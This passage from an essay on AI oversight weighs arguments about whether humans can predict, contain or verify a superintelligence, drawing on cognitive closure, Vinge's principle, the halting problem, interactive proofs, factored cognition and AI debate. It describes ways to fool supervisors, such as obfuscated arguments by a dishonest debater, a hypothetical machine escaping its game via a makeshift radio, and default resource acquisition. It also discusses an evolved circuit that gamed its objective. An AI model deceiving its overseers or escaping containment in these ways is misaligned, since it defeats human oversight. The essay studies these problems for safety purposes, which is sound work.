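Vlerick's main objection is that limits on how we can represent the world need not limit which parts of it we can represent. Suppose one creature locates a point by its coordinates, and another divides space into squares, then divides the square containing the point into smaller squares, and so on. Each may be unable to think in the other's way, but both can locate the same point as precisely as they like. Similarly, an alien's physics might be unintelligible to us while our physics describes the same particles.

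Fodor's argument depends on inferring unreachable truths from limited minds, and Vlerick's argument shows that this inference fails. Vlerick's argument is less reassuring when the thing to be understood is a mind. If a superintelligence designs a drug, chemists might find their own explanation of why the drug works, and that would be enough for many purposes. But it would explain the drug, not the reasoning that led the machine to it. To learn why the machine chose that drug over another, they would need a description of its reasoning small enough for a human to grasp, and Vlerick's argument doesn't guarantee that one exists.

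Vlerick also objects that Fodor, Chomsky and McGinn judge what humans can understand by considering the mind without its tools. McGinn compared our inability to solve certain problems to our inability to fly, and Vlerick replies that we do fly, in aeroplanes. Tools can change how people think as well as how fast. Immanuel Kant argued that the human mind could only conceive of space and time as separate and absolute, but Einstein used mathematics to replace that conception with a different one. To establish that a problem is closed to human understanding, one would have to show that no possible tool could ever help. It is hard to see how anyone could show this, since nobody in Aristotle's time could have foreseen the tools behind relativity.

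Vlerick gives the example of a colour-blind man who learns which objects are red by asking his wife. He can then sort red things from other things without seeing red. This extends his abilities, but it depends on his wife being present and honest. Supervisors who had to ask a superintelligence what its concepts meant would depend on it in the same way.

### Intuition and representation

McGinn's evidence for closure was mostly that the problem of consciousness is bewildering. He wrote that the head spins and no model suggests itself. In *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, Vlerick and Boudry (2017) argue that he conflated two kinds of understanding. Representational understanding means having a true and coherent theory of something, while psychological understanding means finding a theory intuitive, whether or not it is true.

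Finding a theory intuitive is different from discovering a true one. Many people have found it intuitive that the Sun goes round the Earth, and a student can grasp Ptolemy's astronomy perfectly although it is false. Quantum mechanics makes accurate predictions, but perhaps nobody will ever find it intuitive. So McGinn could be right that the true theory of consciousness will always seem bizarre, but wrong that we can't discover it.

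Friedenbach had made much the same distinction when he granted that we might never have an intuition for how a superintelligence thinks. Vlerick and Boudry give him good reason to say this would not matter much, because a feeling of understanding is a poor guide to whether a theory is true, and scientists have often done well to ignore it.

But each of calef's hundred balls is easy to picture, so the size limit is not about intuition. For Vlerick and Boudry, understanding a machine requires a connected web of beliefs that bears on the relevant facts, so an accurate record of the machine, such as a complete program listing, is not enough. Building such a web for a very large system takes time, and their argument is about what is possible in principle.

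They have shown that McGinn's argument for cognitive closure fails, but they acknowledge that they haven't shown the human mind to be free of it.

### Concepts we cannot imagine

David Wolpert (2022), in *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine*, makes a broader case for limits. His first argument is that brains use a great deal of energy, so natural selection should have given us little more intelligence than our ancestors needed on the African savanna. He mentions that we did not even evolve a working memory for more than seven objects. If a complete science requires some ability that neither helped our ancestors survive nor came as a by-product of one that did, we should expect to lack it. This follows, but Wolpert assumes that such abilities exist, which Deutsch would deny.

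Wolpert adds a statistical argument, which he admits is crude. Every other species lacks some ability that it would need to understand physical reality in full. Laplace's rule of succession, an old formula for predicting the next case from a run of identical ones, says that after n cases the probability that the next one will be the same is

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

With a billion species, the chance that humans are the exception comes to about one in a billion.

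We can't infer from other animals' limits whether human understanding is limited too, because we aren't a randomly chosen species. We know that other animals have limits because our science contains things they can't follow. A species that could understand everything would see the same limits in all the others.

Wolpert's most original argument concerns the form of human mathematics. Every mathematical statement is a finite string of symbols from a finite set ("1 + 1 = 2" is a string of five), and every proof is a finite sequence of such statements. Physicists write their theories in this mathematics, and human language has the same form. Some writers have called it lucky that our language happens to be suited to capturing the laws of nature. Wolpert suspects that we simply can't conceive of anything our language doesn't capture. If so, our language would seem well suited to nature even if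 it left much out, just as pheromone trails might to an ant that understood the world through them.

Mathematicians do study infinitely long sentences and other objects that no finite string could spell out. Wolpert replies that they do so in finite textbooks, and so can only refer to these objects without grasping them. Vlerick and Boudry have a different standard for understanding. They think a mathematician who handles infinity correctly in equations has access to it, even if she struggles to imagine infinite space. She is like Deutsch's physicists, who write f(x) for a function they can't calculate. Their standard seems better than Wolpert's, because a mathematician who can prove new things about an object and catch other people's mistakes about it has most of what anyone wants from understanding.

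Even if Wolpert is right about finite strings, his argument does not distinguish humans from the AI systems people are most likely to build, because digital computers also work on finite strings of symbols from a finite set. A superintelligence running on a digital computer would face the same restriction as a human mathematician. It could handle far longer strings, but this is again a difference in speed and memory.

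Wolpert compares humans to a paramecium, a single-celled pond organism that can't answer questions about physics or even conceive of a question. He asks whether we are equally unable to imagine other tools of thought as basic as questions and answers. He means things we could not think of looking for, rather than facts we can describe but never find out, such as the number of cells in a particular dinosaur. This argument does not depend on finite strings.

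One objection to Wolpert's comparison between humans and paramecia is that a paramecium has no language and cannot consider its own limits, whereas we can at least discuss ours. Wolpert anticipates this, replying that a greater mind may find asking questions as beside the point as we find following chemical trails. He also admits that his essay is a finite string of symbols, so by its own argument something beyond its reach might refute it. He says this possibility is no reason to disbelieve the argument, and compares his situation to that of mathematicians, who trust their theorems even though they cannot prove from within a system of axioms that the system is free of contradictions.

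That is a good principle, but it also applies to Deutsch's view. Someone who has other reasons to think that humans can explain everything needn't be troubled by the mere possibility of an unimaginable concept, any more than Wolpert need be by that of an unimaginable refutation. Neither Wolpert nor Deutsch has shown that his view is more than possible. One forum participant thought it was legitimate to ask whether an AI could have a thought no human could ever understand, but that the question had no practical importance, because a machine could be dangerous without such thoughts.

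Wolpert suggests we could find out whether there are things we can't conceive of by asking other intelligent beings. We might learn to communicate with whales, meet extraterrestrials, or build successors with greater abilities than ours, which he expects within 50 to 100 years. If a superintelligence answered "yes", we could understand the answer but would struggle to check it. The obvious proof would be to teach us one of the missing concepts, but if we learned it, that concept would not have been beyond us.

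## Proofs and arguments about predicting a smarter agent

Early in his career, the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge wrote "Bookworm, Run!", a story about a chimpanzee whose intelligence a computer amplifies. He never wrote the important sequel, about the first amplified human. He once tried something similar, but the editor John Campbell rejected it in a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge came to think that writers face this problem whenever they imagine an intelligence greater than their own.

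A novelist has some advantages over a supervisor. She can spend a month on a reply that her character gives in a second, and she can decide that the character's plan will work.

### Vinge's principle

Deep Blue was the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. If you could predict exactly which move it would make in any position, you could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves yourself. So anyone who plays worse than Deep Blue can't predict all of its moves.

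*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) applies this argument to an AI system that designs its own successor. If the system could check what the successor would do in every situation, the successor would not be any smarter. Vinge's principle is the general claim that one cannot predict exactly what a smarter agent will do, because anyone who could would be as smart as the agent.

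Vinge's principle leaves room for predicting some of the moves, and good players do often choose the same move as an engine. Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, studied this by running the engine Rybka 3 on more than 6,000 tournament games and comparing its choices with those of the human players. Suppose, for illustration, that a strong player guesses an engine's move 55% of the time. If each guess is independent of the others, her chance of guessing 40 moves in a row is

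0.55⁴⁰ ≈ 0.00000000004

or about 4 in 100 billion. Even if she were right 90% of the time, her chance would be only 1.5%. She would need to be right about 98% of the time to have an even chance of predicting the whole game.

Regan and Haworth also treat successive moves as independent, but acknowledge that real players' moves often belong to a plan. A player who worked out the engine's plan might get several moves right together, so her true chance could be higher.

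An opponent can be unpredictable without being better. When five moves are about equally good, Regan and Haworth expect a player to choose each roughly 20% of the time, so two equally strong players will often fail to predict each other's moves.

### RandomBlue

Yudkowsky devised a comparison to show that you can know something about an opponent even when you can't predict its moves. Before each of Deep Blue's turns, you write down how likely you think each legal move is. An imaginary player called RandomBlue then picks its move at random using your probabilities, so it plays a move you gave a 5% chance 5% of the time. Your forecast for the next move is the same for both players, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and can reasonably hope to beat RandomBlue, because RandomBlue will eventually make a terrible move.

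The same forecast for every move can go with opposite forecasts for the result, even though the moves decide the result. Suppose that a game contains ten positions where one of two moves wins and the other loses at once, and you can't tell which is which. You would give each move a 50% chance whichever player was choosing. Deep Blue identifies the winning move and plays it all ten times. RandomBlue in effect tosses a coin, so its chance of surviving all ten positions is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. The results differ because only Deep Blue's choices depend on which move wins.

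This can happen only because you haven't worked out everything that follows from the position. Soares and Fallenstein call this logical uncertainty. Their example is a ball that drops through a very complicated machine and comes out of one of two chutes. You could know exactly how the machine works and still not know which chute the ball will come out of. If you could work out chess completely, you would give the winning move a 100% chance, and RandomBlue would play as well as Deep Blue.

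When Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, it has probably found something you missed, and you should expect to lose sooner, whereas an unlikely move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

### Yampolskiy's proof

*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) turns Vinge's principle into a short proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can accurately predict its decisions.

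The proof's weak step is inferring that anyone who can make the same decisions as an agent must be as smart as it is. A general's secretary who has read tomorrow's orders can predict them perfectly, but could not have written them. A person with the machine's complete program and unlimited paper could also work out its decisions by hand, although a second of its work might take decades. Neither is as smart as the agent they predict. The proof therefore applies only to people who rely on their own reasoning and take about as long as the machine.

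Yampolskiy defines unpredictability narrowly, as our inability to predict specific actions "precisely and consistently", and accepts that people can do better than chance. He also cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to simple rules. For some of these grids, running the rules step by step is the quickest way to find the exact future. Israeli and Goldenfeld still found simpler rules that reproduced the large-scale behaviour of some of them.

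Yampolskiy also concludes that unpredictability will forever make completely safe AI impossible. This follows only if safety requires knowing each action in advance. He thinks it does, because countless paths lead to any goal and most have harmful side effects. That is a good reason not to settle for predicting that the machine will reach its goal. But people may be able to show that a machine will avoid a particular harm on every path, even if they can't predict which path it will take.

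### Strategies that nobody foresees

*Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015), an article for the AI safety website Arbital, gives an example of such a guarantee. A novice playing against a modern chess program can't imagine everything it might do on the board, but she knows that it won't knock over the pieces. Yudkowsky calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when we can't foresee all its possible strategies, so for the novice the program is uncontainable on the chessboard but containable in the wider world.

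A machine could be impossible to contain without being smarter than us overall. It might surprise people by searching among possibilities they find hard to think about, even if it performs worse than they would.

Some games are simple enough that a person can contain even a much smarter player. A perfect tic-tac-toe player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies, because people can play the game perfectly too. This holds only while the machine is confined to the game. Arbital's article describes a hypothetical machine that turns its own circuits into a radio, gets onto the internet and pays a bystander to punch its opponent.

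Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* explains that uncontainability depends on whether more computing power keeps producing better solutions. In tic-tac-toe it doesn't, because a person can already find the best move. It also doesn't help much with a combination lock that gives no sign when some digits are right, so a superintelligence that could only try one combination after another would be nearly as stuck as a person. Research, business and war are different, because people keep finding better ways to do them.

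The club player could recognise the bishop sacrifice as a good plan when shown it. In the strong form of uncontainability, we may be unable to do this because the agent knows facts that we don't. People in the eleventh century who wanted to cool a house could have understood the idea of running cold river water over nearby surfaces. But they would not have recognised a sketch of an air conditioner as a solution, because the machine depends on facts they didn't know, such as that a gas cools when it expands.

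The example assumes that nobody runs the air conditioner or explains how it works. Eleventh-century people could probably have understood it after a demonstration and some lessons. So the strong form supports the claim that people can't understand such things in advance, but not that they can never understand them.

It is hard to judge how closely our position resembles that of people in the tenth century, who could not have worked out the limits of twentieth-century technology. It would be surprising if ours were the first generation to know all the relevant laws. But Yampolskiy quotes a reply that we know chemistry well enough to be confident that no agent, however smart, could turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. Nobody knows human psychology nearly as well, and people keep discovering unexpected ways to influence each other. We should therefore expect more surprises from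 a machine that deals with people than from one that only mixes chemicals.

### What computability theory rules out

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, argue for a limit that has nothing to do with how clever people are. They start from the halting problem. Some computer programs finish and others run forever, and Turing proved that no procedure can tell which will happen for every program and every input. Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect detector of harmful programs would be such a procedure:

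1. Take any program T and any input.
2. Write a new program that first runs T on that input, in isolation from the world, and then does something harmful.
3. The new program does harm only if T finishes, because otherwise it never reaches the harmful part.
4. A detector that could tell whether the new program is harmful would therefore also tell us whether T finishes.

No procedure can do this for every T, so no detector can be right about every program. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program and could harm people, and they conclude that it cannot be contained.

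The proof is valid, but it only rules out a detector that works on all programs. We can still prove that some programs are harmless, such as one that prints "hello" and stops.

Harder cases can sometimes be solved too. Alfonseca and colleagues discuss busy beavers, which are tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible before they stop. No procedure can identify them all. In 2016, mathematicians still couldn't say whether about 40 machines with only five internal states ever stopped, so they didn't know whether the five-state record holder, discovered in 1989, was the best. An online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge proved in 2024 that it was. People can therefore sometimes answer a question about one program even when no procedure can answer it for all programs, but it can take a long time. Although this machine's rules fit on an index card, the proof came 35 years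 after its discovery.

Engineers can prove useful things about much larger programs if they restrict the kinds of program they write, as they do for safety-critical tasks such as train scheduling. Alfonseca and colleagues answer that a superintelligence restricted in this way could not help with problems like epidemics, poverty and climate change. They may be right, but their claim is about which machines would be useful, and it doesn't follow from the halting problem.

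The theorem also uses a very strict definition of containment. The supervisor's procedure must block a machine whenever it would do harm and allow it to run otherwise. A cautious supervisor could give up the second requirement and run only machines that have been proved safe. The theorem doesn't rule this out, although the supervisor might then refuse every useful machine.

The argument applies to ordinary computers too. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that we have no proof that opening an app on a phone won't start a nuclear war, yet we use phones every day, confident that it won't. They doubt that we could be as confident about a superintelligence. This is reasonable, since a phone app does not look for ways around its restrictions. But their doubt is based on the machine's ability to adapt, which computability theory doesn't cover.

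### Why powerful predictors must be complex

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) asks how complex a good predictor has to be. His predictors guess the next symbol in an endless sequence of 0s and 1s. A predictor may use unlimited time, memory and data, and it succeeds if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg measures the complexity of a sequence or a predictor by the length of the shortest program that produces it.

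A predictor might guess 0 first and then always guess that the last symbol will repeat. A sequence that always does the opposite of its guess begins with 1. The predictor then guesses 1, so the next symbol is 0, and then it guesses 0, so the next is 1. The sequence alternates 1, 0, 1, 0 forever, and the predictor gets every symbol wrong even though a child could continue the pattern.

The same trick defeats any predictor. The program for the contrary sequence consists of the predictor and a short instruction to reverse each guess, so it is hardly longer than the predictor alone. Every predictor therefore fails on some sequence that is at most slightly more complex than itself. If a predictor p can learn every sequence of complexity up to n, then

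K(p) > n − c

where K(p) is the length of the shortest program for p, and c is a fixed number that does not depend on n. A predictor that can handle every moderately complex sequence must be at least moderately complex itself. Legg adds that similar results hold if the measure of complexity includes computing time.

This is a problem for supervisors if the machine has a good model of them and benefits from surprising them, because it could then behave like the contrary sequence. But the theorem is about predicting every sequence up to some complexity, while supervisors usually have one machine to predict. Legg also shows that any single sequence a computer can generate has a predictor about as short as the program that generates it, because the predictor can run that program one step ahead. Yampolskiy's proof doesn't rule out this slow simulation either, but such a simulation is only useful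 to someone who has the program and can run it fast enough.

A simple predictor can sometimes succeed on a complex sequence. For example, a million random digits followed by endless zeros would take a long program to generate, but someone who always guesses 0 will make many mistakes in the first million digits and none afterwards. Similarly, "Deep Blue will win" is a simple prediction about a complicated machine, and it is correct against most opponents.

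### Predicting the outcome requires knowing the goal

In *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky imagines watching Kasparov play a weaker grandmaster. Yudkowsky is not good enough at chess to tell their moves apart, so for either player he would predict the best move he could see. His belief that Kasparov is the better player affects only his forecast of who will win.

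He can make that forecast because he knows that Kasparov wants to win. His other example is a friend who drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict a single turn, but he can predict that they will arrive. This requires him to believe that the friend wants him to catch his flight, plans well and knows the streets. If he is wrong about what the friend wants, the friend's skill makes his prediction worse, because a friend who secretly wanted to keep him in town would use the same knowledge of the streets to make sure he missed the plane.

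Deep Blue's programmers gave it the goal of winning, which the rules of chess define. A superintelligence's goal may be the hardest thing to find out about it. Yampolskiy quotes Bostrom's suggestion that we could predict the world after superintelligence by working out its creators' values, since their machines would be powerful enough to make the world fit those values. This works only if the machine has the values its creators meant to give it.

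Soares and Fallenstein describe a small case in which Bird and Layzell used a program that evolves circuits to try to make an oscillator, a device that produces a regularly repeating signal. The program instead used the tracks on the circuit board as a makeshift radio, which amplified signals from nearby computers. Someone who knew exactly how the program scored its circuits could have predicted an oscillating signal, but anyone who relied on what the designers wanted would have wrongly expected a working oscillator.

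We can make some predictions about a superintelligence without knowing its goal. Soares and Fallenstein argue that more resources help with nearly any goal, so by default a superintelligence would have a reason to acquire the resources that people now use. This is a useful warning about superintelligences in general, but a supervisor can't use it to check whether a particular plan is harmless.

Supervisors therefore need to learn the goal from the machine's design or behaviour. Deep Blue's programmers could do this easily because they had written the code that scored winning positions higher. Developers of today's AI systems mostly train them on examples and rewards, so they can't look up the resulting goal in the code.

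Soares and Fallenstein wanted a theory that would let an agent trust a smarter successor because of how the successor reasons, without listing everything it would do. Results in logic from the 1930s show that a formal system contradicts itself if it uses the natural argument, which is that its own reasoning is sound and so a successor that reasons similarly must be sound too. At the time, Soares and Fallenstein could report only partial solutions, in simplified models.

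## Checking reasoning that is too long to follow

The computer proof that calef brought up in 2015 was ten million pages long. Reading it nonstop at a page a minute would take 19 years. The reply is that people need to trust only a small program that checks the proof, and this holds no matter how large and obscure the software that wrote the proof is.

If that reply applies to reasoning in general, the size limit matters much less than calef supposed. Supervisors could act on a superintelligence's conclusions without following how it reached them, much as the club player can check a forced mate without knowing how the engine found it.

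### Proof checkers

A proof checker works on proofs in a formal language, where every statement is a string of symbols and a short list of rules fixes which strings may follow from which. One common rule allows "Q" to follow from "P" and "if P then Q". The checker goes through the proof line by line, finds the rule and the earlier lines that each new line relies on, and rejects the proof if the symbols don't fit the rule's pattern. It doesn't use any information about what the symbols mean.

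Each line of a formal proof depends on only a few others, so each line is easy to check however long the proof is. A computer can check all the lines, and people need to understand only the rules and the checking program. The checker's code or the hardware could still contain a fault, but people can guard against this by running several checkers that different teams wrote independently.

The checker can't check whether the formal statement matches what its author meant. In Lean, a widely used proof checker, subtraction on the counting numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. Someone who forgets this may state a slightly different theorem than they intended, and Lean will accept a correct proof of it. So a person still has to read the statement and the definitions behind it. That is usually manageable in mathematics, but nobody knows how to formally define a plan that harms no one.

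A successful check also doesn't explain why the theorem is true. If a ten-million-page proof passed, people would be certain of the result without understanding the reason for it, as they are with the chess endgame databases.

AI systems also write proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, which a small checking program can't read. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences describes a recent test of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three academic systems on problems with human solutions of up to eight pages. The organisers considered human referees essential, partly because AI can solve problems in unconventional ways.

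### Interactive proofs

A proof checker has to read every line of a proof, but a verifier who can ask questions may be able to skip nearly all of the lines. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) describes an interactive proof as an exchange in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weak verifier that a statement is true. An honest prover succeeds if the statement is true, but if it is false, every prover fails with high probability, however cleverly it lies.

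The sum-check protocol, which checks a long sum without adding it up, is a good example. Suppose that both sides know the formula

g(x, y) = x + 2xy + 3y

and work modulo 101, meaning that they keep only the remainder after dividing by 101. The prover claims that the values of g add up to 10 when x and y each take the values 0 and 1.

1. The prover adds up over y only, leaving x as it is. This gives g(x, 0) + g(x, 1) = 4x + 3, which it sends to the verifier.
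2. The verifier tries x = 0 and x = 1 in 4x + 3 and gets 3 and 7. These add up to 10, as they should. She then picks a random x from 0 to 100, say 5, for which 4x + 3 is 23.
3. The prover now has to show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) is 23. It sends g(5, y), which is 5 + 13y.
4. The verifier tries y = 0 and y = 1 and gets 5 and 18, which add up to 23. She picks a random y, say 7, for which 5 + 13y is 96.
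5. The verifier works out g(5, 7) from the original formula. It is 5 + 70 + 21 = 96, so she accepts.

Suppose the prover falsely claims that the sum is 11. It can't send 4x + 3, because that line's values at 0 and 1 are 3 and 7, which don't add up to 11. It has to send another line, such as 5x + 3. Two different lines agree at no more than one point, and these two agree only at x = 0. If the verifier picks x = 5, the prover's line gives 28 when the true value is 23, and the prover has to lie again to defend the 28. It might send 5 + 18y. When the verifier picks y = 7, that line gives 131, which is 30 modulo 101, but her own calculation gives 96.

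The prover has at most a 1 in 101 chance of getting lucky in each round, so a false claim passes with probability at most 2/101, or about 2%. If the verifier runs the protocol three times with fresh random numbers, this probability falls below 1 in 100,000. A superintelligence that knew the protocol perfectly would have no better chance, as long as it couldn't predict the verifier's random numbers.

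With two variables, the verifier would have saved time by adding up the four values herself. With 100 variables there are 2¹⁰⁰ values, or about 10³⁰, and she still needs only 100 rounds and a single calculation from the formula. (She would also use a much larger number than 101, because the prover gets a chance to be lucky in every round.)

Adi Shamir used this method to prove a theorem, published in 1992, about verifiers who work in polynomial time, meaning that their work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Such a verifier can check the answer to any problem that a computer could solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computer would take. One such problem is whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a modest limit on the number of moves. There may be more possible games than atoms in the universe, but a prover that had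 worked out the answer could convince a verifier who had examined almost none of them.

This is the best result for a weak supervisor of a strong machine, because she doesn't have to trust the prover or be nearly as clever. But the prover may need impossibly long to work out its replies, and the supervisor learns only that the answer is right.

Chen and colleagues point out that the computation also needs an exact mathematical definition, so the theorem doesn't carry over to reasoning that consults human judgement along the way. The sum-check example suggests why. The claim was about the values of g when its inputs are 0 or 1, but the verifier caught the lie by calculating g(5, 7). If g had instead recorded a person's verdicts on four questions, labelled (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), there would have been no question (5, 7) to ask.

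### Splitting a problem among many people

Most of what a supervisor wants to know, such as whether a contract is fair or a plan is wise, depends on human judgement. One proposal for answering such questions is factored cognition, which splits a problem into pieces small enough for one person to handle without knowing the rest. If this works in general, a large group could check reasoning far too long for any one member to follow.

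*Factored Cognition*, a page by the research organisation Ought, lists a relay for programmers among its projects. In late 2018, according to *solving math problems by relay*, each player spent ten minutes on a mathematical programming problem, then passed the code and notes to someone who had seen none of the earlier work. The groups solved some of the problems, but less efficiently than one person working alone.

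One player recalled opening ten-page documents with no clear next step and sometimes spending the full ten minutes reading. The player made the most progress when an earlier player had left a small, separate job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Debugging was harder to hand over because it often required understanding both the problem and the code. An observer thought little could be concluded from the experiment, since the choice of problems, the teams or the software might have caused the difficulties.

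Ought (2020) then tested whether people could at least judge an argument piece by piece. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert supported the claim with smaller claims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw only one step of the argument, and the claim passed only if the judges accepted every step.

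The analysis covered 49 claims and 2,722 judgments. When judges saw only the claim, their verdicts were right for 55% of the claims, about the same as guessing. Adding quotations raised this to 65%, and adding smaller claims as well raised it to 69%. But Ought chose the rules for combining the judgments after seeing the data, and a different rule lowered the accuracy to 55%. Under the rule that gave 69%, only one false claim passed, but 14 of the 24 true claims failed.

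Many of the mistakes happened because the relevant information was spread across the review. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats", which the reviewer meant as insults to immature adults. Remarks throughout the review together made their age clear, but no short quotation did. The judges saw small pieces of something that made sense only as a whole, which is the situation calef feared.

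Requiring every step to pass also makes longer sound arguments more likely to be rejected. If judges wrongly reject one sound step in ten, and their mistakes are independent, a sound argument passes 66% of the time with four steps and 0.5% of the time with fifty. Ought hoped that better instructions and deeper arguments would help, but the experiment went no further than two levels.

Critics of factored cognition accept that many problems can be split into parts, since assembly lines depend on it. But they argue that some insights can't be split, and that supervising a superintelligence this way could fail on a single important problem that needs one. They also worry that people in a large group are more likely to pass along a persuasive wrong answer than a dull correct one, even if everyone is honest.

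A defender can reply that a person who spends years on a problem also works in pieces, stopping each evening and returning to their notes the next day. The relay player thought the game felt a lot like that. But people returning to their own work remember much that they never wrote down, which a newcomer with ten minutes doesn't know. The experiments were too small to show how much of that knowledge good notes could replace.

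### Debate

In factored cognition, people examine every piece of an argument. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a method in which a human judge examines only one piece. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and each tries to show the judge the weakest point in the other's case.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of an AI that writes a large change to a program while a second AI looks for faults. The second AI claims that one function returns the wrong value for a particular input. The first defends the function step by step, and the dispute narrows to one call to a library of shared code. The first AI cites the library's documentation, and the second answers that the live system runs a different version. A person can then check which version the system runs and decide which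 AI is right, without reading the rest of the program.

If the debaters halve the disputed part each round, they can narrow a million steps to one in 20 rounds. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that, in theory, debate lets a weak judge decide the same range of problems that Shamir's theorem covers, even when the reasoning depends on human judgement. The opposing debater finds the false step, so the judge never has to ask anything like question (5, 7).

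The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Chen and colleagues add that debate needs two systems of equal ability, one of which must be truthful. Whether training would produce a truthful debater depends on whether lying is harder than refuting a lie, which may vary by subject.

Most experiments on debate have used language models as both debaters and judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite three from 2023 and 2024 and say they show some positive signs that debate makes judges more accurate on standard datasets. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence about a superintelligence, because the debaters were far less capable than today's models and experimenters can only score a judge on questions that somebody has already answered.

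### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on tests of debate with human debaters and human judges. Dishonest debaters found several tricks, most of which had a remedy. For example, a debater could make an ambiguous statement and decide later what it had meant. This would be easy to remedy with AI debaters, by saving a copy of the debater when it makes the statement and letting the opponent question that copy.

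Barnes and Christiano found no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments. These are long arguments in which both debaters know that some step is wrong, but neither knows which.

They illustrated the idea with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. Computers can quickly show that it isn't prime, but nobody has found its factors. Suppose a dishonest debater says RSA-2048 is prime because it has no factors below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows this is wrong, but can't say which half is false without learning something about the factors. The dishonest debater can then split each half into smaller ranges, and a judge who checks one small range will almost certainly find no factor in it.

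Barnes and Christiano didn't think this trick would succeed, because the honest debater could explain to the judge why factors are so hard to find. They were more worried about physics questions, such as those about icebergs or a ball on a string. For all the questions they studied, it seemed possible to build false arguments that they couldn't tell apart from honest ones.

Their method was to choose a relevant smaller claim that would have about a 50% chance of being true even if the main answer was wrong, and to argue that it supports the answer. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has made enough false assumptions to prove almost anything.

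If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false, a judge who checks 100 of them at random has a 10% chance of finding the false one. Otherwise, the judge sees 100 correct steps, as in a sound argument. The honest debater can only insist that there is a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument.

Barnes and Christiano think the problem arises because an expert's reasons for believing something can be very different from any argument a layperson could follow. An expert may be rightly confident because of concepts and instincts that took years to acquire. To convince a layperson, she would have to replace these with a much longer argument made of simple steps, and her expertise might not help her find a mistake in that argument.

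*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes the same difficulty for AI. Reasoning may be short when written in steps an AI can judge, but too long for the AI even to write out in steps a human can judge. Suppose each of a machine's steps takes 100 simpler steps to spell out, each of those takes another 100, and each of those takes 100 more before a person can follow. One step for the machine is then a million for the person. This is calef's argument about larger pieces, and it shows that dividing the work among more people or adding a second AI doesn't automatically solve the problem.

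*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) avoids obfuscated arguments by having the debaters write out the whole argument in steps that a human could judge. An honest debater with realistic computing power can then always win, and the human has to judge only a fixed number of steps, however long the argument is. But the method doesn't help when the argument is too long to write out.

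### Estimating where the flaw might be

The 2025 protocol from Brown-Cohen and colleagues makes the honest side's job easier. One AI, the prover, splits its claim into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, only has to say how likely each is to be true. The prover then chooses one and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this on the chosen claim until they reach a claim a person can judge, and the prover earns rewards along the way for correctly pointing out the estimator's errors.

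Suppose the prover defends a false conclusion with ten smaller claims. All ten would have to be true, but one is false, and neither AI can tell which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true, while maintaining that the conclusion is false. If the prover picks one and says that 90% is too low, it has nine chances in ten of gaining 0.1 and one chance in ten of losing 0.9. Its average gain is

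0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

so it gains nothing from the trick. The estimator has defeated a bad argument without finding the flaw.

However, a dishonest estimator can use the same figures against a sound argument. If all ten claims are true and the estimator still gives each a 90% chance, an honest prover can gain only 0.1 by objecting. With 1,000 claims at 99.9%, it can gain only 0.001. Each small doubt is hard to refute, but together they make the conclusion look unlikely.

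Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore promise success to an honest prover only when its argument is stable. Suppose each smaller claim has a chance of at most ε of being wrong. The argument is stable if

chance that the conclusion is wrong ≤ ρ × ε

for some fairly small number ρ. Their example is a claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, which makes ρ equal to 4. In a proof of 1,000 steps, where any single mistake is fatal, ρ is 1,000.

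An honest prover with only an unstable argument will lose, even if both AIs know that the conclusion is true. The protocol therefore errs on the side of rejecting good arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical claims in Lean and reserve the new protocol for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

That would leave out arguments that are both fragile and informal. An argument that a machine can't escape its containment is probably both, because a single overlooked way out would make it wrong, and the ways out might involve human guards as well as software.

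Training under this protocol should lead the prover to answer nearly all questions correctly, but the judge may still be wrong about any particular one. This guarantee is less reassuring if one of the questions is whether to let the machine do something irreversible. The computation required also grows exponentially with the number of smaller claims in each round, so the prover has to split its argument into only a few claims at a time.

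An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that caused an error in its main theorem. Three of the paper's authors later found and corrected the error. Proof checkers help catch such mistakes because they reject a proof when the theorem doesn't follow from the definitions as written.

### Spot checks

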